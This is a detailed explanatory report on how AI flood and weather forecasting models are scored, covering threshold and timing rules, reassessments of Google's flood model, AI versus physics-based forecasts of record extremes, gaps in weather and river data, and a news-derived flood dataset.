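To calculate precision and recall, the researchers set separate flood thresholds for the modelled flow and the flow recorded by the river gauge. For a 10-year return period, each threshold was the flow reached once in ten years on average in that record. A forecast counted as a hit if the modelled flow crossed its threshold no more than two days before or after the gauged flow crossed its own. They tested return periods of 1, 2, 5 and 10 years.

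By this rule, the model's nowcasts had a higher F1 than GloFAS's on 70% of rivers for 2-year floods and on 49% for 10-year floods, or 76% counting ties. The scores were modest. For 5-year floods, the model's average F1 ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific, while GloFAS's ranged from 0.15 in South America to 0.32 in Europe. The paper's claim of "reliability" means only that the model is more reliable than GloFAS, which readers could easily miss.

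### One flood under four rules

Suppose a river's gauge record puts its 10-year flood at 1,000 cubic metres per second. The model underestimates this river's flow, so its own 10-year flood is 700. On Tuesday the river passes 1,000 and later peaks at 1,100. The model's flow passes 700 on Thursday and peaks at 750.

| | Forecast may be two days out | Forecast must have the right day |
|---|---|---|
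| **Separate thresholds (700 and 1,000)** | Hit | Miss and false alarm |
| **Observed threshold for both (1,000)** | Miss | Miss |

This forecast is a hit under the rule that Nearing and colleagues used. It is a miss with the observed threshold, because the modelled flow never comes near 1,000. With separate thresholds and a same-day rule, the single late forecast counts as two errors, a missed flood on Tuesday and a false alarm on Thursday.

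Separate thresholds can also make a good forecast look bad. Suppose the 10-year flood on another river is 1,000 in the gauge record and 950 in the model, and both the real and the modelled flow peak at 980 on the same day. The forecast is perfect, but it counts as a false alarm because the modelled flow passed 950 while the real flow stayed below 1,000.

### The reassessment of Google's results

Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, used Google's published forecasts and evaluation code but changed the rule for what counts as accurate. They applied the observed threshold to both the river and the model, and required both to cross it on the same day. They tested only nowcasts. Forecasts for later days would do worse because they also include errors from the weather forecast.

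Only about 260 of the 5,065 rivers had a 100-year flood on record, so Li and colleagues pooled the floods from all the rivers before calculating the scores.

| Flood size | Floods missed, original rule | Alerts that were false, original rule | Floods missed, strict rule | Alerts that were false, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 66% | 68% | 94% | 93% |
| 50-year | 79% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
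| 100-year | 86% | 83% | 94% | 99% |

Under the strict rule, the model caught about 6% of 10-year floods, and 7% of its alerts for them were correct. For 100-year floods, about 1% of its alerts were correct. Li and colleagues call the share of alerts that were false a "false positive" rate, but it is the false alarm ratio defined earlier, which is a share of all alerts rather than of days without a flood.

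The figures under the original rule are harder for Google to dispute because they use Google's own definition of a hit. Even with separate thresholds and two days' leeway, the forecasts missed about two in three 10-year floods, and about two in three alerts did not match a flood of that size.

Timing accounts for much of the difference between the two rules. When Li and colleagues kept the separate thresholds but required forecasts to get the day right, the median F1 for 5-year floods fell from about 0.42 to under 0.20. They conclude that Google deployed the system too early and that it risks misinforming people who rely on it to decide whether to evacuate, especially in poorer countries.

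Under strict scoring, an alert for a 100-year flood counts as false if the river then has a 60-year flood, although few people who had left their homes would call that a false alarm. So a false alarm ratio of 99% doesn't mean that the river stayed within its banks after 99 of every 100 alerts.

Precision also falls as events become rarer, even if the model gets no worse. Suppose a system catches 60% of flood days and raises a false alarm on 1% of other days. If 100 days in 10,000 are flood days, it has 60 hits and 99 false alarms, so its precision is 38%. If only 10 are flood days, it has 6 hits and about 100 false alarms, so its precision is 6%. For this reason, *Hapi* (2026), a paper on another river model, uses F1 to compare models on floods of the same size but not to compare a model's skill across flood sizes.

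Under the strict rule, recall stayed at about 5% or 6% from 10-year to 100-year floods, while precision fell from 7% to 1%. The rarity of larger floods could produce roughly this pattern on its own. Rarity alone does not explain the drop in recall under the original rule, from 34% to 14%.

Date labels can also affect a forecast's score. Google's *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (2023), the data archive released with the *Nature* paper, labels each day's average flow with the following day's date, because that is when the averaging period ends. Duku, in *Enhancing flood forecasting reliability in data-scarce regions*, and Ozer and colleagues both moved Google's dates back by a day before scoring the forecasts. Without that step, a forecast with perfect timing looks one day late and fails a same-day test.

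Li and colleagues don't mention the shift. The Google code they adapted may have corrected for it, but if it didn't, their same-day results understate the forecasts' accuracy. Even with the right labels, a same-day rule can count a good forecast as wrong, because the weather data follow days in Universal Time while many gauges follow local days. A flood that arrives around midnight can therefore fall on different dates in the two records.

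Li and colleagues also argue that a model that does badly on the 5,065 rivers, which they describe as gauged, can't be trusted on rivers without gauges. But in the main test by Nearing and colleagues, the model had not trained on gauge records from the river it was forecasting. If Li and colleagues reused those forecasts, as seems likely, their scores already measure how the model performs without such records. It would probably score higher on rivers whose records it had trained on.

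### When a biased or late forecast is still useful

Forecasters commonly correct for a model's bias by setting thresholds from the model's own flows. If a model always shows 70% of the true flow, they can issue a warning when it shows 700 instead of 1,000. GloFAS works in a similar way. *Range-dependent thresholds for global flood early warning* (Alfieri, Zsoter and colleagues, 2019) proposed different thresholds for different lead times, because a model's typical flows drift as lead time increases. In that study, a single fixed threshold stayed consistent with six-week forecasts at only 27% of locations.

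Forecasters have to work without an observed threshold on an ungauged river, because nobody has the flow records needed to set one. Li and colleagues accept that separate thresholds have their uses, but they object to relying on them alone as evidence that a system gives accurate warnings of real floods.

That objection is strongest for users who need the actual flow, such as an engineer deciding whether to open a dam's gates or a planner working out which streets will flood. Correcting the alert level doesn't help them unless someone also corrects the forecast flow. A village committee may only need to know that the worst flood in ten years is coming. But correcting the alert level works only if the bias is steady. If the model predicts 70% of the true flow in one storm and 110% in the next, no single threshold will suit both.

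The choice of thresholds can greatly affect how rare a flood appears. During Storm Henk in January 2024, the river at Straimont, Belgium, peaked at about 57 cubic metres per second. This was roughly a 5-year flood according to the gauge's record, but at least a 20-year flood according to the thresholds of AIFL, the ECMWF model described earlier. The ratings differed because AIFL's 20-year threshold for this river was about 30% too low.

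Six days ahead, AIFL forecast a peak of about 50, which was useful and fairly accurate. But anyone who reported the model's severity class instead of its flow would have warned of a flood four times rarer than the one that occurred. Taccari and colleagues nevertheless cite the case as an example of AIFL identifying a "20-year flood signal". Straimont is one of the rivers where AIFL's flood thresholds are less accurate. On average across rivers, the model's thresholds for 10-year and 20-year floods are about 90% of the real ones.

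How much timing error is acceptable also depends on how the forecast is used. A one-day error may not matter on a large river, where a flood can last for weeks, but it can make an alert useless on a small one. The direction of the error matters too, but the two-day window counts an alert as a hit whether it comes a day early, when it may still save people, or two days late, when it can't. Li and colleagues point out that this is especially odd for a nowcast, because a model could show a flood today that struck two days ago and still be scored as correct.

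Li and colleagues tested a two-day window and a same-day rule but nothing in between, so their results don't show how the model would do with one day's leeway. Neither rule matches what most people warned of a flood would want. A more useful test would accept an alert that came somewhat early, reject one that came late, and set the limits by how fast the river rises.

### How Google's model compares with others

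In tests by Li and colleagues, changing the thresholds lowered the scores, but Google's version 1 still beat GloFAS under both kinds of threshold.

Duku's study supports this ranking on 470 rivers in Africa and South America, using observed thresholds and corrected dates. Duku scored the models by the critical success index, which divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. The index for the river in the opening example, with 6 hits, 4 misses and 14 false alarms, is 6/24, or 0.25. Google's model scored slightly higher than GloFAS, and every model's score rose as the permitted timing error grew from zero to two days.

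Duku's study tested Bakaano-Hydro, a model that calculates runoff for each square kilometre, traces it downstream and passes the result to a neural network. Bakaano-Hydro scored about as well with no leeway on timing as Google's model did with one day's leeway. This is promising for models that track where in a basin the rain falls, but the test favoured Bakaano-Hydro. The scores covered 1982 to 2016, and Bakaano-Hydro had trained on 1989 to 2016, so its training data included most of the floods. Google's model had also trained on the rivers in the comparison, but Bakaano-Hydro had trained only on these two continents, and it used a corrected reconstruction of past weather that no forecaster would have on the day.

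Beating GloFAS is also a limited achievement, because GloFAS gives broad guidance for the whole world and many countries have models that engineers have calibrated to local rivers and dams. Li and colleagues argue that Google should have compared its model with those local models before calling it ready for use.

The choice of benchmark affects how accurate a machine-learning forecast appears. Owen's *Keeping Humans in the Loop Improves Flood Forecasting* reports a 2026 study in California and Nevada that compared machine-learning models with the system used by forecasters at a regional river centre. The forecasters' system was generally better at predicting flows and flood peaks from 1 to 96 hours ahead, and the machine-learning models did better only at very short lead times. In the Czech trial described earlier, however, Google's model was about as good as locally calibrated ones. Many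 of the countries where Google's forecasts would matter most also lack the local expertise available in California, so the realistic alternative there may be GloFAS or no forecast at all.

Taccari and colleagues compared AIFL with version 1 of Google's model at 1,218 stations. Google's model had the better median scores, with a KGE of 0.68 against 0.64 and an NSE of 0.62 against 0.52, and it had the higher KGE at 57% of stations. AIFL did better at 55% of stations on basins smaller than 1,000 square kilometres, while Google's model did better on most large basins. AIFL failed badly more often. Its KGE was below zero at 125 stations, and Google's model did well at many of them.

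Taccari and colleagues give the test period as 2021 to 2024, but Google's public archive of version 1 ends in 2021, so the two sets of forecasts being compared can overlap for at most one of those years.

### No false alarms and no floods caught

Taccari and colleagues also scored AIFL's flood alerts and, unlike Nearing and colleagues, published the results under both kinds of threshold. In every case, an alert had to be for the right day to count as correct.

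| Flood size | Floods caught, separate thresholds | Alerts that were false, separate thresholds | Floods caught, observed thresholds | Alerts that were false, observed thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-year | 39% | 15% | 50% | 58% |
| 5-year | 14% | 14% | 35% | 63% |
| 10-year | 0% | 0% | 25% | 71% |

With separate thresholds, AIFL catches no 10-year floods. It also raises no false alarms for them, so its precision is listed as 100%, but a system that never issued an alert would do equally well. Taccari and colleagues describe AIFL as conservative and note that having few false alarms helps to keep users' trust. That is true for the smaller floods, but for 10-year floods and above, the listed precision is not evidence of accuracy.

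With observed thresholds, AIFL detects a quarter of the 10-year floods, but about seven in ten of its alerts are false. It detects no floods with a return period of 20 years or more under either rule.

These results are puzzling because AIFL's own thresholds are on average lower than the observed ones. Switching to observed thresholds should therefore make alerts rarer, yet both hits and false alarms increased. Taccari and colleagues explain the low number of false alarms by saying that a model whose predictions are too high also has higher thresholds, but elsewhere they say that AIFL's thresholds are too low. They also conclude that AIFL caught a third of 50-year floods, which their own results contradict. The figures for large floods are therefore best treated as provisional, although none of the explanations would make AIFL reliable at detecting such floods.

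### Version 2 and the missing flood scores

All the flood-detection scores for Google's model so far in this section are for version 1. Li and colleagues thank Google's researchers for commenting on a draft of the reassessment, but Google does not appear to have published a reply.

In April 2026 Cohen and colleagues evaluated version 2 on 1,223 rivers, using the NSE as the main measure. On gauged rivers, they found that its nowcasts had a median NSE of 0.83, which is high for a global model. Its forecasts six days ahead on those rivers were about as accurate as version 1's nowcasts. On ungauged rivers, the gain was one day. The larger gain was on rivers where a local service could also feed the latest gauge readings into its forecasts, which version 2 does not do.

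The evaluation has no flood-specific scores, such as how many floods version 2 detected, how many of its alerts were false, or how far off it was on the height and timing of peaks. Everyone who commented on the paper's substance in the journal's open review raised this. The referee Dai Yamazaki asked Google to at least acknowledge the gap as a limitation. Wenzhong Li, a referee who had no part in the reassessment of version 1, objected that Google tested a model of daily river flow but called it a flood forecasting system. Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz pointed out that Google had reported scores for 1-year to 10-year floods in 2024 and had now dropped them.

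The objection matters in practice because the NSE can favour a forecast with no flood in it. Suppose a river rises by 100 cubic metres per second on Tuesday and is back to normal on Wednesday. A model that forecasts the right rise a day late is wrong by 100 on both days, so its squared errors total 20,000. A model that forecasts no rise at all is wrong by 100 only on Tuesday, so its squared error is 10,000 and it gets the better NSE.

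This effect could have helped Version 2, because adding GraphCast's weather forecasts raised the NSE but made the forecast flow vary less. Konold and Schulz warn that the flattening grows with lead time, so the model may underestimate peaks most on the days where Google reports the largest gains. Yamazaki thought the NSE might also have risen because the model predicted the timing of floods better, which would benefit warnings. Scores for individual floods would help settle this, and Konold and Schulz believe Google could produce most of them from data it has already released.

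In early November 2026 the journal's page still showed no reply from Google to the reviewers and no revised paper.

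## Forecasting events more extreme than any on record

A 50-year flood is rare on any one river, but a training set covering thousands of rivers contains many for a machine-learning model to learn from. Even so, version 1 of Google's model missed most such floods. Forecasting a flood or storm stronger than any in the training data is a different problem, because the model has no examples of one.

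Record-breaking events tend to do the most harm, because people prepare for the disasters they remember. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) note in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that losses tend to be particularly large when an event far exceeds the previous record or follows a long quiet period. For example, a family that stayed dry upstairs in the last three floods has good reason to go upstairs again, but may drown if the next flood covers the roof.

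Cyclone Idai struck central Mozambique on the night of 14 March 2019, killed hundreds of people and left some 2 million in need of aid. Communities there had long experience of cyclones. *Future Fit* (Stephens, Young and colleagues, 2026), a Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre report, attributes the devastation to the storm's scale, which far exceeded what the country's systems were designed for. It cites an estimate that climate change accounted for 21% of the flood damage. For people who already know cyclones, the most useful part of a forecast is how much worse the next one will be, which a machine-learning model may get wrong.

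The argument that these models cannot forecast unprecedented disasters has four steps:

1. A machine-learning model learns only from past events.
2. An unprecedented disaster is unlike anything in that past.
3. A model cannot forecast an event stronger than those it learned from.
4. A physics-based model can, because the laws of physics still hold when a record falls.

Step 1 is broadly true of the models described so far. The other three are true in some cases and false in others.

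### The highest flow an LSTM can predict

For some LSTMs, step 3 follows from the arithmetic. Each memory cell's output, h, is a gate value of at most 1 times a tanh, so it always lies between −1 and 1. In a common design, the forecast flow q is a weighted sum of these outputs plus a constant:

q = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

The predicted flow can never exceed b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|, however much rain falls. Training fixes the weights, so it also fixes this ceiling.

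Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained an LSTM with 64 cells on 196 Swiss basins and calculated the highest flow it could predict. This ceiling was 73 mm a day, measured as a depth of water over the whole basin, or about 84 cubic metres per second for a basin of 100 square kilometres. The network therefore could not have reproduced the August 2005 flood on the Chli Schliere stream, which reached 183 mm a day and was in its training data. So few days exceeded 73 mm that a higher ceiling would probably have improved the training score very little.

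Baste and colleagues then replaced the rain on 201 very wet days with the amounts that Swiss engineers use to design for 50-year, 100-year and 300-year storms. As the storms grew, the LSTM predicted that a smaller share of the rain would become river flow. In a real basin the share usually rises, because soaked soil can't absorb much more.

The ceiling doesn't fully explain this result, because the cells were not completely full, especially in one-day storms. The gates also limit how much a day's weather can add to a cell. That amount is i × g, and since neither the input gate i nor the candidate g can exceed 1, their product can't either. Once both are close to their limits, another 100 mm of rain barely changes the amount added.

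A hybrid model did not show this fault. In the hybrid, an LSTM sets the parameters of a conventional water-balance model, which then calculates the flow. The conventional part has to account for all the water, including any extra rain. The experiment had no real floods of this size for comparison, and it changed the rain without changing the temperature or sunshine. It shows that the standalone LSTM's response is implausible but can't show how large the error would be in a real flood.

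More cells and more varied training data raise the maximum flow an LSTM can predict. Baste and colleagues added 531 American basins to the training data, which helped but didn't reliably solve the problem. LSTMs did less badly in tests that withheld large floods from training. In a 2022 test by Frame and colleagues, an LSTM predicted the most extreme American floods better than one conventional model and only slightly worse than another.

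The 73 mm ceiling applies to one small network, not to Google's. But in the open review of Cohen and colleagues' version 2, Konold and Schulz asked Google to discuss the problem. They also pointed out that Google's training weights every day equally, so rare floods have little influence on the model.

### Withholding the strongest cyclones

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested step 3 directly. A "gray swan" is an event physically possible but absent from the record. The researchers created artificial ones by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model.

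The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. From the reanalysis for 1979–2015, they deleted every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones, along with a quarter of the data. They trained five copies of the model on the remaining data, five on the full data, and five on data with a random quarter deleted but the strong storms kept. They then tested all the copies on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, each of which fell below 970 hectopascals.

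The copies whose training data included strong storms forecast the strengthening fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The copies trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals. All their forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 began with the storm weakening. Even when a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, these copies predicted that it would weaken towards the intensities in that data.

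A forecaster could not have spotted the failure from the output. The usual scores would not have revealed it either, because the copies trained without strong storms were about as good as the others at forecasting everyday weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone tracks.

The same experiment also undermines step 2. Sun and colleagues trained more copies of FourCastNet after deleting strong storms from only one ocean region. The copies trained without strong western Pacific storms still forecast many Pacific cyclones below 970 hectopascals, and on 3 of the 13 they did about as well as copies trained on the full data. They had evidently learned from similar storms in other oceans. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help, probably because they form differently and their winds relate differently to pressure.

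A disaster can be unprecedented where it strikes but still resemble events elsewhere in a model's global training data. Zhang and colleagues cite Dubai's record rainfall of 2024, which GraphCast predicted well, possibly because it resembled past storms in other regions. Similarly, a cyclone on a scale new to Mozambique may resemble past cyclones in the Pacific.

The experiment was also harsher than real forecasting. Forecasters would not remove the strongest storms from the training data, and the next record cyclone will probably exceed the old record by much less than a Category 5 storm exceeds a Category 2. Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to have the same weakness, but they tested only one, which is now several years old.

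Storms can also be unusual in the path they take. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested Pangu-Weather, another AI model, on typhoons from 2020 to 2024. The model forecast tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on the few typhoons that turned suddenly, such as Khanun in 2023.

### Records for heat, cold and wind

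Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast on real record-breaking heat, cold and wind. For each square of a global land grid and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in the reanalysis for 1979–2017. They counted each 2020 value beyond these extremes as a record, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can account for thousands of these records. Many pose little danger, since an unusually mild January day counts as a heat record.

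Over the whole year, most of the AI models were more accurate than ECMWF's model. For record-breaking events, ECMWF's model was more accurate at almost every lead time, although the gap narrowed beyond five days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues say the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

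Training on squared error could produce much the same pattern without any cap, because it pushes forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the old record is 39.5°C, and on days with certain weather, 36, 38, 40 and 42°C are equally likely. A perfect forecast of the average is 39°C. When the record is broken, the temperature averages 41°C, so the forecast is on average 2 degrees too low. When the temperature is above 41°C, the forecast is 3 degrees too low. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the model has forecast the average correctly.

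ECMWF's high-resolution forecast simulates one physically possible future, so it doesn't flatten peaks as the AI models do. Testing only on days that broke records therefore favours it. To address this, Zhang and colleagues added tests that counted false alarms or selected days by what was forecast rather than what was observed, and ECMWF's model still did better. But the AI models in all of these tests each produced a single smoothed forecast.

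In June 2026, Zhang and Engelke said they were starting to test AI ensembles and suspected that these had similar limits (Dumé, 2026, *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*). In October, two studies by other groups found otherwise, at least for temperature.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two Google AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat records set in 2022. A record counted as missed if it was hotter than every scenario in the ensemble. ECMWF's ensemble missed 39–45% of records, depending on lead time, and Google's two missed 9–21%. When London broke its record on 19 July 2022, every scenario in ECMWF's forecast from 36 hours ahead was too cool, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial chance of temperatures close to the one recorded.

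A simple statistical correction, fitted to ECMWF's forecasts from 2018 and 2019, cut the centre's miss rate to 9–16%, about the same as Google's. But the corrected forecasts predicted records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred, while the AI ensembles predicted them at nearly the right frequency.

These results depend on which data the forecasts are checked against. The reanalysis contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the operational estimate. With the reanalysis, the AI ensembles lost much of their advantage and did worse than ECMWF's at some lead times. The researchers also checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 stations. The AI ensembles again did better, but they still missed about half of the station records, compared with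 62–63% for ECMWF.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind. In forecasts made two days ahead, all four scored better than ECMWF's ensemble on heat and cold records, and three scored better on wind records. For some models, the advantage on wind shrank or disappeared when the wind broke records by wide margins and lead times were long.

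For heat, the AI ensembles' advantage grew as the margin over the old record widened, but this may not refute the idea of a cap. Only 28 cases exceeded the old record by more than two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes, and on those the forecasts of Google's WeatherNext 2 were about 18% worse than ECMWF's. WeatherNext 2 did better overall because it gave less probability to extreme records that never happened, whereas ECMWF's ensemble predicted them about eight times too often. Fewer false alarms are useful, but they don't help people facing a heatwave that does break the record by that much.

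There is therefore only weak evidence that machine-learning models generally fail on record heat, but better evidence that they underestimate storm strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2 located the storm more accurately than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. However, it underestimated peak winds, and ECMWF's ensemble came closer. These comparisons of record events leave out rain, which matters most for floods. Zhang and colleagues excluded it because the reanalysis is unreliable for rain, and neither October study of records covered it.

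### Physics-based models in a warmer climate

Step 4 is true of the equations of motion, but physics-based models are also tuned to past observations. A warming climate can make that tuning out of date, just as it can make a neural network's training data a poorer guide.

In *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of river model on 1960–1990 data from 918 basins in Central Europe, then tested them on the warmer years 2000–2023.

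| Model | Median NSE | Loss of NSE in the warmer period |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.74–0.79 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Hybrid | 0.68–0.71 | 0–0.03 |
| Conventional water-balance model | 0.53–0.56 | 0.02–0.03 |

Of the three kinds of model, the LSTM lost the most accuracy but remained the most accurate. It also overestimated the effect of warming on high flows, predicting that they would fall by 7–13% when they fell by 4–10%. In basins fed mainly by snow, all three lost similar amounts of accuracy. A forecaster still has reason to prefer the LSTM for the next few years, but someone planning a dam for 2080 might choose the hybrid. The test doesn't show which model would best predict a flood larger than any on record.

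### Training and planning for storms that never happened

If a model fails because its training data lack strong events, researchers can try adding artificial ones. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the weather from which Hurricane Fiona developed in 2022. The real storm moved north over the Atlantic, but the altered one turned west towards the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. The researchers found similar alternatives for four other hurricanes and suggest using such storms for training and emergency planning.

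Artificial storms are only as realistic as the model that produces them. Sun and colleagues warn that AI systems trained repeatedly on their own output can deteriorate, and they consider storms from physics-based models more promising. Training on these storms would improve AI forecasts but keep them dependent on physics-based models. Zhang and colleagues recommend running AI and physics-based models side by side, which seems sensible while there is so little evidence on wind and rain.

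Stephens and colleagues recommend that aid agencies also hold regular exercises for plausible events worse than any in the past. They reviewed 40 published plans for anticipatory action and found that only 18% considered how hazards would change. Under the other plans, even a perfect forecast of a record flood could trigger aid designed for a smaller flood.

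## Missing data: rivers, past disasters and people

Many countries keep few records of their weather, their past floods or where their people live. Missing measurements of rain and river flow make forecasts less accurate. Gaps in the records of past disasters leave less data for training a model and little for checking it. When population maps leave people out, forecasters underestimate the harm a flood will do, even if they predict the water correctly.

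### Weather stations and the fund that pays for them

Since 2023 every country has had to share a basic set of weather measurements through the Global Basic Observing Network, according to Markus Repnik, who directs a UN fund for weather stations. The measurements come from ground instruments and upper-air stations, which launch weather balloons. WMO's *SOFF in Action* (2026) puts the shortfall at nearly 90% across 77 of the world's poorest countries and small island states.

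Repnik's fund is the Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF). According to its *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026), only 9% of the required ground stations and 13% of the required upper-air stations in these countries report to the agreed standard. Across 39 fragile and conflict-affected states, only seven ground stations report.

These percentages reflect broken or unreliable stations as well as ones that were never built. WMO's *Closing the gap in observations* says that many existing stations in these countries have stopped working or report irregularly, and that Africa has far fewer stations for its size than the global standard requires. Repairs and data links can therefore close part of the gap. Rwanda went from one compliant station to four by upgrading ground stations and connecting them to the international data system. In Madagascar, power cuts used to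 stop the national forecasting centre, but solar panels now keep it running day and night.

Missing weather data harm AI forecasts as well as conventional ones, because both start from an estimate of the current weather. In ECMWF experiments that SOFF cites, adding observations in regions with few stations cut forecast errors by over 30% in Africa and by up to 20% in the Pacific. SOFF uses these results to raise money. They apply only to forecasts around 12 hours ahead, and the benefit for a seven-day flood forecast is still unknown. In October 2025 SOFF's committee backed further experiments on forecasts one to five days ahead, on cyclones and on AI models.

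Between 2022 and April 2026, donors pledged about $153 million to SOFF, which approved $126 million of spending on stations in 23 countries. The number of countries had risen to 26 by July. More than 100 have asked for help, and SOFF says it needs another $150 million by 2027. The clearest effect of the shortage so far is delay. In February 2025 SOFF postponed requests from Bangladesh, Cuba and Zambia for lack of money, and approved them a year later. WMO has cut staff as donor contributions have fallen, according to Health Policy Watch's *WMO Calls for Countries to Ramp Up Early Warning Systems*, but SOFF received nearly $50 million in new pledges in 2025.

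There are other obstacles besides money. In the Solomon Islands, crews have to clear unexploded bombs from the Second World War before they can build. Disasters can also destroy the instruments needed to forecast the next one. In Cabo Verde, a flood in August 2025 damaged existing weather stations. Two of the country's four planned stations have been sending data to the global network since June 2026, according to Inforpress' *Two weather stations in Cabo Verde are now transmitting real-time data* (2026).

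The global network covers weather but does not include river gauges, so a country could fully meet the network's standard and still have no record of how its rivers respond to rain.

### How much accuracy a river gauge adds

Cohen and colleagues measured how much accuracy version 2 of Google's model loses without local gauge records. They compared its forecasts for the same rivers with and without those rivers' records in the training data, and made this comparison both with and without GraphCast's weather forecasts. The scores are Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies.

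| Forecast | Median score with local records | Median loss without them |
|---|---|---|
| Nowcast, without GraphCast | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Nowcast, with GraphCast | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Seven days ahead, without GraphCast | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Seven days ahead, with GraphCast | 0.64 | 0.10 |

The losses appear to be medians of the differences on individual rivers. Subtracting the median score on ungauged rivers from the median score on gauged rivers gives a larger gap. For forecasts seven days ahead, for example, version 2 with GraphCast has a median score of 0.64 on gauged rivers and 0.48 on ungauged ones, a difference of 0.16.

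GraphCast improved forecasts for both gauged and ungauged rivers, but it helped gauged rivers more, which widened the gap between them. This may be because the network can learn from a river's own record how each source of weather data tends to be wrong over that basin. In the open review of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, the referee Wenzhong Li asked Google to say in the abstract or conclusion that GraphCast increases the penalty for having no gauge.

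The real penalty may be larger than these figures. Every "ungauged" river in the test has a gauge, but the researchers withheld its record from training and used it for scoring. Such rivers often have gauged neighbours, and Konold and Schulz warned in the same review that tests tend to overstate a model's accuracy when neighbouring rivers stay in the training data. A model has no such neighbours to learn from when the nearest gauge is hundreds of kilometres away.

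Dams make the lack of flow records a bigger problem. On ungauged rivers, version 2's gain over version 1 was smallest where lakes and reservoirs cover much of the basin. Modellers can get a reservoir's volume from global maps, but they need a flow record to learn when its operators usually release water.

### Adding local records to a global model

National services often hold flow records that they can't or won't share, so global models are trained without them. A service can use its own records to adapt a global model to one river by fine-tuning, the method also used to adapt AIFL to real weather forecasts. The service continues the model's training on that river's history, and the model keeps most of what it learned about rivers in general.

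Ryd and Nearing (2025), in *Fine Flood Forecasts*, trained an LSTM on 6,375 basins and then fine-tuned it separately on each of 159 randomly chosen basins. They repeated this with eight copies of the global model to make sure that the results did not depend on one training run.

| Model | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one river only | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Global model | 0.47 | 0.58 |
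| Global model, fine-tuned on the river | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The mean rose more than the median because fine-tuning helped most on rivers where the global model did badly, but the global model's performance on a river explains only about 11% of the variation in the gains. Fine-tuning made the forecasts worse in 22% of cases, so a service has to test the fine-tuned model on years left out of its training.

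The 159 rivers were already in the global model's training data, so the experiment shows the gain from a second round of training focused on a river's record. A service with private records would add a river the model had never trained on, and the gain could well be larger.

Fine-tuning needs only past records and little computing power, whereas feeding the latest gauge readings into each forecast requires a gauge that reports every day. But fine-tuning can't help on a river that nobody has measured.

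### Checking forecasts on rivers without gauges

Google checks some of its forecasts for ungauged rivers against satellite images. Cohen describes a method that uses radar images, which show water through cloud. One program sorts each image into wet and dry areas, and another classifies the pattern as a flood or not. Google treats a location as validated if floods in the images coincide with days when the modelled flow exceeded its 10-year level.

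The satellite passes over a given place only once every 12 days, so it has about a one-in-six chance of passing during a two-day flood. Many places therefore have no flood images. Google also accepts a location if a similar one nearby has passed the test. This raised the number of validated locations by 30%, but for those locations Google assumes that the basins are similar, which a check should test.

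Flood Hub also has a layer for experts with almost 250,000 forecast points in more than 150 countries. It includes "virtual gauges" that Google has not verified, either because there is not enough data to test them or because their forecasts were tested and were not good enough. Cohen says these forecasts can still be useful to governments and charities that have nothing else, which is reasonable if users know whether a gauge is untested or failed its test.

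### Turning news reports into flood records

River gauges are little help with urban flash floods, which often happen far from any gauge. To learn what causes them, a model needs a list of where and when they happened, and the existing lists are short. The Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), run by the UN and the European Commission, has about 10,000 entries and focuses on high-impact disasters. Satellite archives mostly contain large, long-lasting floods, because clouds hide the ground and a short flood can be over before the satellite's next pass.

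*Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) describes how Google built a much longer list of past floods from newspapers. The software collects articles about floods in 80 languages and translates them into English. Gemini, Google's language model, then separates reports of real floods from articles about warnings or flood policy. It works out the date of each flood, so that "last Tuesday" in an article from Thursday 12 March becomes 10 March. It also picks out the place, down to a neighbourhood or street if possible, and the software matches this to an area on Google Maps.

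The resulting public dataset, Groundsource, contains 2.6 million flood records from more than 150 countries since 2000. When Google's researchers checked a sample by hand, 60% of the records had both the right place and the right time. They judged 82% accurate enough to be useful, for instance because the district was right or the date was within a day of the flood's peak. If the sample is typical, nearly half a million records are not accurate enough to use. Groundsource contains between 85% and 100% of the severe floods that GDACS recorded from 2020 to 2026.

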